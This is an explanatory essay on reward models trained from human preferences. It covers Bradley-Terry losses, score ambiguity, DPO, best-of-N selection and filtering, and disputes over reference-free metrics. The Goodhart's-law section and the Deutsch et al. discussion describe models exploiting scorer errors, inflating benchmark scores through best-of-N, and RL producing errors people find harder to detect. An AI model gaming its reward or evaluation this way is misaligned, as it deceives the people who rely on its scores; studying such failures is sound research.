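# Reward models trained on human preferences as quality scores and as filters for generated data

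## How a reward model scores a response without a reference answer

A reward model is a language model converted to take a prompt and a response and output a single number, which estimates how much people would like the response. It does this without a reference, meaning a human-written example answer to compare the response against. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chat model to get high scores from the reward model, which can score millions of responses, far more than the thousands people could judge. Developers have since used these scores to evaluate finished models and to decide which machine-generated examples are good enough to train on.

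Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" Answer A is "Boil the egg for sixty minutes." Answer B is "About six minutes, then cool it in cold water." ROUGE, a metric from research on automatic summarisation, measures how much of a reference appears in the answer. If the reference is "Boil the egg for six minutes", answer A contains five of its six words and answer B contains two, so the single-word version of ROUGE gives A 0.83 and B 0.33, even though A would overcook the yolk. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how much of the answer appears in the reference. Its simplest form also scores A higher, because the reference contains five of A's six words but only two of B's nine.

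The example is contrived, and adding a second reference in B's wording would fix it. But adding references takes a lot of work. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out that people must write and check every reference, that many tasks need several because the same information can be phrased well in many ways, and that a metric performs badly when its references are few or poor. For an open-ended request, such as one for a poem or advice about a quarrel, no list of references could cover every good response.

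A reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input, and outputs a score. For the same prompt, it might score answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 2.0. Any information a reference answer would have supplied has to be in the model's weights already, either from its original training on text or from its later training on human choices between answers. The developer no longer needs a reference answer for each prompt, but has to trust that what the model learned can substitute for one.

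### From preference pairs to a number

Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Developers replace the final layer, which normally turns this vector into probabilities for the next token, with a linear layer that has a single output. In the standard implementation, described by Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt and response go through the network together, and the hidden state at the last token is multiplied by the new layer's weights to give the score. In a model that works from left to right, the last token is the only position whose hidden state can depend on the entire response.

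The new layer's output is meaningless at first, so developers train it on preference pairs. They sample two responses to a prompt and ask a human labeller which is better. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. For InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through its training data, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update. Most developers also stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

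A preference pair contains no number, only a winner. The link from winners to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 and which people have used since to rate sports teams from match results. It gives every competitor $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and says that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any real number, the probability becomes

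$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then consists of making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

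$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs.

With the egg, B scores 2.0 and A scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 out of 100 labellers would choose B. If the labeller chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20. If the labeller chose A, it is $-\log 0.18$, about 1.70. Training adjusts the gap in proportion to the error in the prediction, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. If 82 percent of a large group of labellers choose B, the adjustments in the two directions balance when the gap is about 1.5, and the gap settles there.

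The gap in score therefore reflects how much labellers agree, and does not directly measure how much better one answer is. If everybody thinks that B is very slightly better than A, training on their choices favours a large gap. Some developers have tried to include the strength of preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the $\sigma$, so that a pair that labellers had marked as far apart needed a wider gap in score to reach the same loss. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns from it at larger scale. Lambert describes the usual practice as plain binarisation, which keeps only which answer won and discards the rest of the information.

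*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true for the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used for football matches, to describe how people compare texts. Each response must have a fixed underlying utility. Each labeller must judge by that utility plus a personal bias, and the difference between a labeller's biases towards two responses must follow a logistic distribution across labellers. The logistic shape is partly a convenience, since a Gaussian distribution gives a very similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The fixed utility is the bigger assumption, because if labellers split into groups that want different things, the model can only treat their disagreement as noise around a common value.

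Sun and colleagues also point out that the data are sparse. On a public chatbot arena, where people vote between anonymous models, about 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, or some 26,000 each. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in exactly one comparison, far fewer than classical theory requires to estimate a separate score for each competitor. Reward modelling avoids this problem by fitting one function from the text's internal representation to a number, so a comparison about eggs also shifts the scores of answers about rice. A reward model can therefore score a response that no labeller has seen, but that score is always an extrapolation.

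### What pairwise training leaves open

Suppose that $r(x,y)$ is a trained reward model, and make a second one by adding a constant that depends on the prompt but not on the response: $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For any preference pair,

$$r'(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r'(x,y_{\text{rejected}})=r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})+c(x)-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-c(x),$$

and $c(x)$ drops out. The loss depends only on this difference, so the two models fit the data equally well. Add 10 to both egg answers and they score 12.0 and 10.5, with the same probability of 0.82 and the same loss of 0.20. Add 10 on the egg prompt and subtract 10 on a prompt about tax, and still no preference pair in the dataset tells the two versions apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put all reward functions that differ by such a term into one equivalence class and call the ambiguity a well-known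 under-specification of this family of models.

Pairwise training determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their absolute level, which can vary from one prompt to the next. A single score therefore has no fixed meaning. Lambert describes the output as the relative likelihood that a text is chosen, but that likelihood depends on the response it is compared with. For a score of 2.0, $\sigma(2.0)$ is 0.88, which is the probability of beating a response to the same prompt that scores exactly zero, and training does not determine how good that response is. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If labellers compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

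In a real network, $c(x)$ can't vary freely from prompt to prompt, because the same weights produce all the scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how score levels vary across prompts in six publicly released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, half of them trained on pairs and half on ratings. On prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in the models' scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt, compared with approximately zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer dataset, 26 percent of the variance in human ratings was between prompts, and the models' average score per prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. On this evidence I hesitate to call the levels arbitrary, but they mix a real signal about quality with a lot of variation that human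 raters don't share.

Earlier RLHF work, as Rafailov and colleagues note, fixed the constant by normalising the scores to a mean of zero for every prompt. The average answer to an easy question then scores the same as the average answer to a hard one, whether or not people would rate them the same. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, for which the constants no longer cancel. But labellers then have to make odd judgements, such as whether a decent answer about eggs is better than a decent answer about tax.

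### Ratings, translations and written judgements

Training on ratings fixes the level of the scores more directly. Labellers grade each response, for instance on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, and the model learns to minimise the squared difference between its score and the grade. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a large model trained this way. Suppose two responses to one prompt have grades of 3 and 1. One model scores them 2.5 and 1.5, and another scores them 5 and 3. The second model has a lower Bradley-Terry loss (0.13 against 0.31) because the gap between its scores is wider, but the first has a far lower mean squared error (0.25 against 4). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into a part that measures mistakes within the prompt and a part that measures the distance between the mean score and the mean grade. For the second model, the within-prompt part is zero, so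 the whole error of 4 comes from the level, which doesn't affect the pairwise loss.

The level is then only as reliable as the grades. Two labellers may mean different things by a 3, and in HelpSteer a single person graded each response. Grades also cost more to collect well, which is one reason most public data for reward models come as pairs. Many rating datasets record several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a model can have one output for each. To get a single score, somebody then has to choose one output or a weighting of them. ArmoRM, one of the six models in *Poolwise*, has published benchmark results for its combined output, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran their main analyses on its helpfulness output alone. Other designs fall between pairs and grades. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward combines the pairwise loss with regression on attributes, and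 WildReward-8B learns ordered levels of satisfaction that its developers inferred from users' interactions with chatbots.

In machine translation, scoring an output without a reference is called quality estimation. COMET-QE takes a source sentence and a translation, computes features of both with a multilingual language model, and predicts the score that a human evaluator would give. The field has an unusually good supply of labels because an annual shared task on evaluation metrics compiles new human judgements. Translations are also easier to score than chat responses. The source sentence already contains nearly everything that a correct translation should express, so it can largely substitute for a reference, whereas a request for a poem specifies very little of what the poem should contain.

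Generative reward models write an assessment before they give a score. CE-RM-4B, from *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone. It then assesses the response against them in writing and ends with a grade from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, which a simple rule extracts from the text. Because the criteria don't depend on the response, the model judges every response to the same prompt by the same list. Hu and colleagues also tried this approach on Qwen3-Max, a larger general model, by prompting alone. Its accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 79.8 percent with direct grading to 83.0 percent.

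CE-RM-4B is trained on about 5,700 preference pairs, after a warm-up on examples written by Qwen3-Max. For each pair, the model writes several assessments of each response, each with a grade from 0 to 10. An assessment of the chosen response earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected response's grades that are lower than its own. This reward depends only on the order of the grades within a prompt, so it would be the same if every grade for a hard prompt rose by a point. It therefore doesn't make the scale absolute, though the warm-up examples probably give the scale some stability.

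An LLM judge can look the same as a reward model from outside, but it is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. It has not been trained for the task, and it writes its judgment as text rather than outputting a score directly. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, which instructs the judge to compare two answers impartially, avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and give a verdict of A, B or a tie. Changing what the judge rewards takes new instructions, while changing what a Bradley-Terry or regression model rewards takes new labels and more training. Scalar models, including COMET-QE, return a number directly from the network and give no reasons. A generative reward model writes its judgment as an LLM judge does, but it has been trained to agree with preference labels. The terms are used loosely, and Lambert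 treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms.

Judges also tend to score more coarsely than a reward model's linear layer, which almost never produces a tie. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two closed models grade each response ten times and averaged the grades, but 27 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied under one judge and 36 percent under the other.

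Outcome reward models and process reward models learn from labels of correctness rather than human preferences. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution ends in the correct answer, and a process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. Because they need correctness labels, both suit mathematics and similar fields where someone can check the result.

### What developers do with the score

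In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards responses that score higher. Left alone, this would drag the policy towards whatever text happens to score highest, including text unlike anything that labellers compared. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

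Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the first probability distribution has moved from the second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. Implementations subtract the penalty from each response's score. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write answer B, the penalty is $0.1\times\log 20$, about 0.3, and B's score falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

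In the exact solution to this objective, the best policy's probability for each response is the frozen model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B were the only possible answers and the frozen model gave each a half, the best policy would write B 82 percent of the time with $\beta=1$ and 95 percent of the time with $\beta=0.5$. The open level of the scores does not affect the best policy, because adding a prompt-dependent constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

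Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs this solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward and get $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, depends only on the prompt, so in the Bradley-Terry loss it cancels like any other $c(x)$. What remains is

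$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right),$$

a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Reward models come back in by a side door, because developers often use one to decide which of several generated responses is "chosen" and which is "rejected".

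To evaluate a language model, one runs it on a fixed set of prompts and averages the reward model's scores for its responses. When two language models answer the same prompts, any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a given prompt cancels in the difference between their averages. When the prompts differ, one average may be higher only because the reward model gives high scores to any response to those prompts.

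Selection chooses among candidate responses without changing them. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, often while a user waits for an answer. Rejection sampling does this in advance and uses the winners for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. Both methods need only the order of the scores within each prompt, which pairwise training supplies. A developer can also set a threshold $\tau$ and keep every generated example that scores at least that high, whatever its prompt. The same cutoff then applies to answers about eggs and answers about tax, so the constant $c(x)$ no longer cancels. Translation researchers were filtering training data with reference-free metrics by 2022.

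## Arguments for and against one score as training objective and evaluation metric

A training objective must rise as responses improve, and an evaluation metric must be higher for the better of two models. A score that matched human judgement on every possible response would meet both requirements, and any new labels that improved it would help with both training and evaluation.

Errors in reward model scores matter more in training than in evaluation. An evaluation averages scores over a finished model's responses, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring responses, some of which score highly only because of an error. Much of the dispute is about how serious this problem is and whether scoring without a reference answer makes it worse.

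### The case for treating metrics and rewards alike

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes in full how reward models resemble evaluation metrics. Both take generated text and return a measure of its quality, and developers want both to agree with expert raters. Most metrics cover one task each, while reward models cover many. Gehrmann thinks the two research communities should share methods and tests but mostly don't.

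Text generators traditionally learn to predict the next word of a human-written text, but developers then judge them by a metric such as BLEU on text they generate by themselves. Researchers named this mismatch exposure bias in 2016. One remedy was to train directly on the metric with reinforcement learning, which researchers tried for translation, image captioning and summarisation. Those metrics counted words shared with a reference, so models learned to produce the right words in broken sentences. To counter this, researchers mixed next-word training back in or added handmade terms to the reward. Later metrics that compared meaning instead of wording reduced the problem considerably. BLEURT, a learned metric for translation, came out in 2020 and was evaluated in the field's shared task on metrics. Other researchers tested it as a reward the next year.

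RLHF originated separately, in research on game playing and robotics. When OpenAI researchers applied it to summarisation in 2020, they compared ROUGE with their preference data but left out the newer learned metrics and the existing collections of human judgements. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for generated text and does not evaluate its reward model.

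To measure the separation, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, which yielded about 10,000 citations per field per year. A citation counted as crossing between fields if the cited paper's title or abstract contained the other field's signal words, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10 percent crossed. Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning, while 15 to 20 percent of those in metric papers were to other metric papers. Gehrmann left out the keyword "evaluation" because nearly every paper contains it, so the count misses some relevant papers and the true share is probably higher. The separation still looks real, but citation counts don't measure whether either field would gain from reading the other.

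### Two small experiments

Gehrmann ran two experiments to show that there is something to gain. The first used the hard translation pairs from RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. The benchmark's creators had tested large language models but no translation metrics, and concluded that hard pairs needed more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a reference-free metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, with the two best models from the original tests. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, where random guessing would get 50%.

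| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi ranks first only for translation into Chinese. It is one point behind Aya for translation into German, last for translation from German, and 18 points behind GPT-4o for translation from Chinese. It averages 68 over the four directions, while the others each average about 72. Gehrmann's summary, that it does best on non-English output, is true of the average for translation into German and Chinese, where CometKiwi scores 77, Aya 74 and GPT-4o 70.5. These are good results for a model about a sixtieth of Aya's size, but a developer could not simply substitute it for the others.

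The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries. Gehrmann gave six LLM judges the same instructions as the human raters and asked them to judge, yes or no, whether each summary was attributable to its source article. Over 7,793 test examples, the judges' verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.42 to 0.50, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. A dedicated model reached 0.59, but it had an advantage over the LLM judges because it was fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's own training data. Gehrmann also cites other researchers who found LLM judges ahead of dedicated metrics in similar set-ups, and leaves open which approach is better.

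Gehrmann presents both results as evidence that reward-modelling techniques lag behind metrics. In each case, though, the methods that lost were general language models prompted to judge. CometKiwi is closer in design to a reward model than they are, because it was trained on human ratings and returns a single number without using a reference. I read the experiments as support for training a scorer on human judgements of the task at hand, whether it is called a metric or a reward model.

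Gehrmann does not recommend using one score for both training and evaluation. In Gehrmann's view, the two fields should share methods, but neither a metric nor a reward model can replace the other. A reward model has to reflect a company's own policies, such as which requests its chatbot should refuse, so its scores transfer badly to another company's products. Training and evaluation also need accuracy at different levels. A metric can rank ten translation systems correctly while misordering many individual pairs of translations, because the errors average out over a test set. DPO trains on individual pairs, so it can't rely on that averaging.

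### The argument that a reference-free metric is a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that nobody should measure progress with a reference-free metric at all. They start from a formal observation. A text generator assigns scores to possible outputs $y$ for an input $x$ and searches for the best one. A reference-free metric $M(x,y)$ also assigns a number to every pair of input and output, so one can treat it as a generator whose ideal output is

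$$g(x)=\arg\max_{y} M(x,y).$$

They argue that a developer can therefore search directly for high-scoring outputs without a better model. They also expect the metric to favor systems similar to its underlying model and to penalize text that is better than that model's own, including human-written text.

The formal observation is correct but proves less than it seems to. A program that checks completed Sudoku grids is also a function of a puzzle and an answer, and the correct solution maximises it, but someone who has the checker still has to search for the solution. A human judge who reads a prompt and a response fits the definition too. If a metric agreed perfectly with that judge, maximising it would produce exactly what the judge wanted, so any harm has to come from the metric's errors.

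For reward models, the equivalence is fairly literal. A reward model, a frozen language model and a value of $\beta$ together define a specific policy, through the formula that Rafailov and colleagues invert to derive DPO. Searching for the best response to a prompt requires only the order of the scores, so rewards are sufficient even though they are not probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. By contrast, Prism-src, one of the metrics in the 2022 study, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model.

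Deutsch and colleagues then tested how easy it is to find outputs that score highly. They used translations from 2019 by 10 to 20 systems per language pair, and two collections of news summaries. For Prism-src, they ran the underlying translation model and took its top-ranked output. For COMET-QE, they generated candidates with an existing translation system and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, which scores summaries by generating and answering questions, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most. These outputs beat every competing system on the metric used to produce them. For German to English, reranking raised the best COMET-QE score from 0.347 to 0.478.

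On reference-based metrics, however, the optimised outputs were often average or worse, and on one collection the summaries built for QuestEval came near the bottom. In one example, a German sentence about a man with a bad hangover became "he has only one powerful cat", because *Kater* means both "hangover" and "cat". Prism-src scored that translation higher (−0.4) than the correct human one (−1.6). Nobody collected human ratings of the optimised outputs, so the evidence on their average quality comes from other metrics.

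The method works unchanged with reward models, since keeping the highest-scoring of several candidates is best-of-N. A developer whose benchmark score comes from a reward model could raise it by sampling more answers per prompt and submitting the highest-scoring one for each. A reference-based metric is harder to exploit this way when the test references stay hidden. Hiding them doesn't prevent exploitation during training, where the training references are available and models have learned to exploit ROUGE.

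The evidence of bias towards similar models is more mixed. Deutsch and colleagues used each metric's optimised outputs as pseudo-references (machine-written stand-ins for human references) and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled them. Resemblance correlated with the metric's own scores at 0.95 on average for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. I don't think these correlations establish much by themselves, because good translations tend to resemble each other, so a fair metric's scores would also correlate with resemblance to any decent translation. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues looked for signs that Prism-src ranked similar systems too high and found none. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias can exist without having affected those rankings.

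The scores for human-written references are better evidence. From German to English, all but one of the machine systems scored higher than the human translations on Prism-src, and nearly all the summarisation systems beat the human summaries on QuestEval. The effect was weaker for COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that this is because COMET-QE learned from human judgements of quality, including judgements of human translations, whereas the other two metrics contain models trained directly or indirectly to do the task they evaluate. Reward models also learn from human judgements, so the strongest results against Prism-src don't necessarily apply to them. But developers build reward models from language models that generate text, and researchers have found that reward models give higher scores to text from their own base model.

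### What dropping the reference costs

Deutsch and colleagues recommend paying for human-written references wherever possible. How much a reference adds seems to depend on how much the scorer has already learned from human judgements.

In *SSR-Zero*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to translate between English and Chinese under several rewards. These included COMET, which scores a translation using the source and a reference, and CometKiwi, which uses only the source. The final scores average two larger metrics, XCOMET-XXL, which uses a reference, and CometKiwi-XXL, which doesn't. Training with COMET raised the score from 74.0 to 87.8 into English and from 75.3 to 87.0 into Chinese. Training with CometKiwi raised the scores to 87.9 and 86.8, respectively. Yang and colleagues call the results similar.

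The COMET figures are suspect, though. In the preprint of the study, which Yang and colleagues published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, all fourteen match the figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main results to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The comparison with COMET therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. The CometKiwi figures do not have this problem, and they at least show that a reward that doesn't use reference translations can produce large gains on these metrics.

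The same study also used language models as judges, with and without a reference in the prompt. With a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B as judge, adding references raised the final scores by 0.4 for translation into English and 1.1 for translation into Chinese. When the model in training judged its own translations, adding references raised the into-English score by 0.4 but lowered the into-Chinese score by 1.1. The figures for a third judge, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, are identical with and without references, which looks like another copying error.

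Outside translation, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit for LLM judges. Eleven open models picked the better response from pairs that people had already compared, across five datasets. The judges agreed with people 73.7 percent of the time with the researchers' best reference-free prompt, and 79.1 percent of the time with a reference answer from GPT-4o and explicit instructions on how to use it. Weaker judges gained most. Agreement rose from 61.2 to 69.6 percent for the smallest Mistral model, but only from 85.6 to 85.9 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, presumably because its training had already covered most of what the references contained.

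Shi and colleagues then used such judges to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained each model to imitate reference answers that DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, had written for 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about 40 dollars. Each model then generated five answers per prompt, and a scorer picked the best and the worst as a preference pair for DPO. ArmoRM, the trained reward model, was one of the scorers. They tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use an LLM judge to compare answers with GPT-4's.

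| Scorer used for DPO | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE against the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, no reference | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

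Removing the reference from a self-judging model lowers results by 2.3 to 5.6 points. ArmoRM, which uses no reference, does about as well as the reference-guided judge on Llama. On Qwen it is 3.2 points behind on AlpacaEval and 1.9 behind on Arena-Hard, though the Arena-Hard gap is within the margin of error. A reward model trained on enough feedback thus seems to make up for most of the information a reference would provide. ROUGE, which uses the reference but only counts shared words, does worse than every other scorer in the table.

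All of these rows depend on references, because every model had already imitated them. When Shi and colleagues applied ArmoRM to the original models without that step, the results were lower than with imitation alone on three of the four measures. The references were also machine-written, which makes them pseudo-references in Deutsch's terms, and a judge that uses them rewards resemblance to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a model that resembles it will do well on those benchmarks whether or not people would prefer its answers.

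### Goodhart's law and the second scorer

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a reward model's training score is $r_1=q+e_1$, where $q$ is the true quality of a response and $e_1$ is the error. Selecting responses with a high $r_1$ favours both high quality and upward errors. If training raises $r_1$ by 2 points, of which 1 is quality and 1 is error, an evaluation with $r_1$ will show an improvement of 2. With stronger optimisation, all of the increase can come from error, and in experiments quality has fallen while the score kept rising.

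The practical reply is to evaluate with a second scorer, $r_2=q+e_2$, that played no part in training. If $e_2$ is unrelated to $e_1$, $r_2$ rises by 1 on average, which is the true improvement. If the two errors have equal spread, are jointly normal and correlate at 0.8, $r_2$ rises by 1.8, so it still includes four fifths of the inflation even though it comes from a different model.

Yang and colleagues' results may contain an example. They trained one model on CometKiwi scores and another on its own judgements. On CometKiwi-XXL, a larger metric from the same line as the reward, the CometKiwi-trained model scores higher on all three test sets in both translation directions, by an average of 1.2 points. On XCOMET-XXL it scores lower in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.3. The differences are small, and XCOMET belongs to the same wider family of metrics, so it isn't an independent check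 either. But a reader who saw only the CometKiwi-XXL scores would have judged the CometKiwi-trained model to be better. Human ratings favoured the self-judging model over Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, but they did not cover the CometKiwi-trained model.

Two reward models can share errors for several reasons. If they were trained on the same preference pairs, both will have learned the same labellers' biases, such as a preference for long answers. If they started from the same base model, they represent text in similar ways and are likely to confuse the same things. The connection can also be indirect. Gehrmann points out that developers commonly use automatic metrics, including LLM judges, to produce training data for reward models, and pay little attention to which ones. A developer who then evaluates with the judge that labelled the data is, in effect, using the same metric for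 training and evaluation.

Even scorers from different companies can make many of the same errors. In Gehrmann's summarisation experiment, GPT-5 matched the human label on 70.2 percent of examples and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9 percent, but they agreed with each other on 89 percent. Since the question had two possible answers, both must have been wrong on about 22 percent of examples, compared with about 8 percent if their errors were independent. Gemini made about three quarters of the errors that GPT-5 made. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, because human raters agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. If raters err independently and equally often, about 16 percent of the labels are wrong. Gehrmann attributes the agreement to the two models relying on similar features in the text. The experiment tested LLM judges and provides no direct evidence about trained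 reward models, but two reward models with a common base or common data have more reasons to make the same errors.

A developer could estimate the overlap before choosing an evaluator. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC removes differences that do not affect the best policy, then computes the correlation between what remains. A small distance limits how differently policies trained on the two rewards can perform. However, a high correlation does not show whether an evaluator shares the training reward's errors, because two accurate scorers will also correlate. Separating shared errors from shared accuracy requires human labels on the kind of responses that optimisation produces, where the errors are likely to differ from those on ordinary text.

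With human evaluation, the training objective and the metric no longer share weights, but they can still share some errors. The reward model was trained on people's choices, so a response style that appeals to hurried labellers may also appeal to hurried evaluators. Gehrmann cites work by Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can produce errors that are harder for people to detect. He also notes that existing metrics and reward models outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so a useful human check often needs experts, and those who can judge long answers are hard to hire.

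## Tests of reward scores against human judgements

A reward model can agree with people on one test and do poorly on another. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The model gave the higher score to the answer the voter preferred only 56.6 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50. But its scores put 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the researchers used it to train a chatbot, voters rated the trained version no higher than the original.

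These results address three separate questions: whether a score picks the better of two responses, whether it ranks whole systems correctly, and whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a model trained with it. A filter keeps or discards individual responses, so it depends on how accurate the score is for each one.

### Picking the better response

The most direct test is to count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that a person preferred. Frick and colleagues did this with 16,038 votes by 6,120 people, leaving out ties. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6 percent of the votes, and a group of LLM judges together agreed with 68.6 percent. A baseline that favours the longer answer agreed with 59.8 percent, a higher share than five reward models achieved, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron.

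Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among voters. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A, a scorer that always picks A will still disagree with 30 percent of them. Each comparison in this dataset received a single vote, so the data can't show how close 66.6 percent is to the highest possible accuracy. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 59.2 and 64.6 percent for ten reward models, most of them from 2024, on the same votes.

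Tests can avoid this noise by using responses that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. The reward model scores all four and gets the point only if the good one scores highest, so random guessing would get 25 percent. Models score about 20 percentage points lower than on the original RewardBench, where many had scored near the maximum.

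| Domain | Prompts | How the bad responses fail | Range among the 21 leading models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 67.4–87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "answer without the letter u" | 35.0–66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 61.7–89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the chatbot should refuse | 88.1–96.9 |
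| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 80.5–98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other responses are right | 67.2–90.6 |

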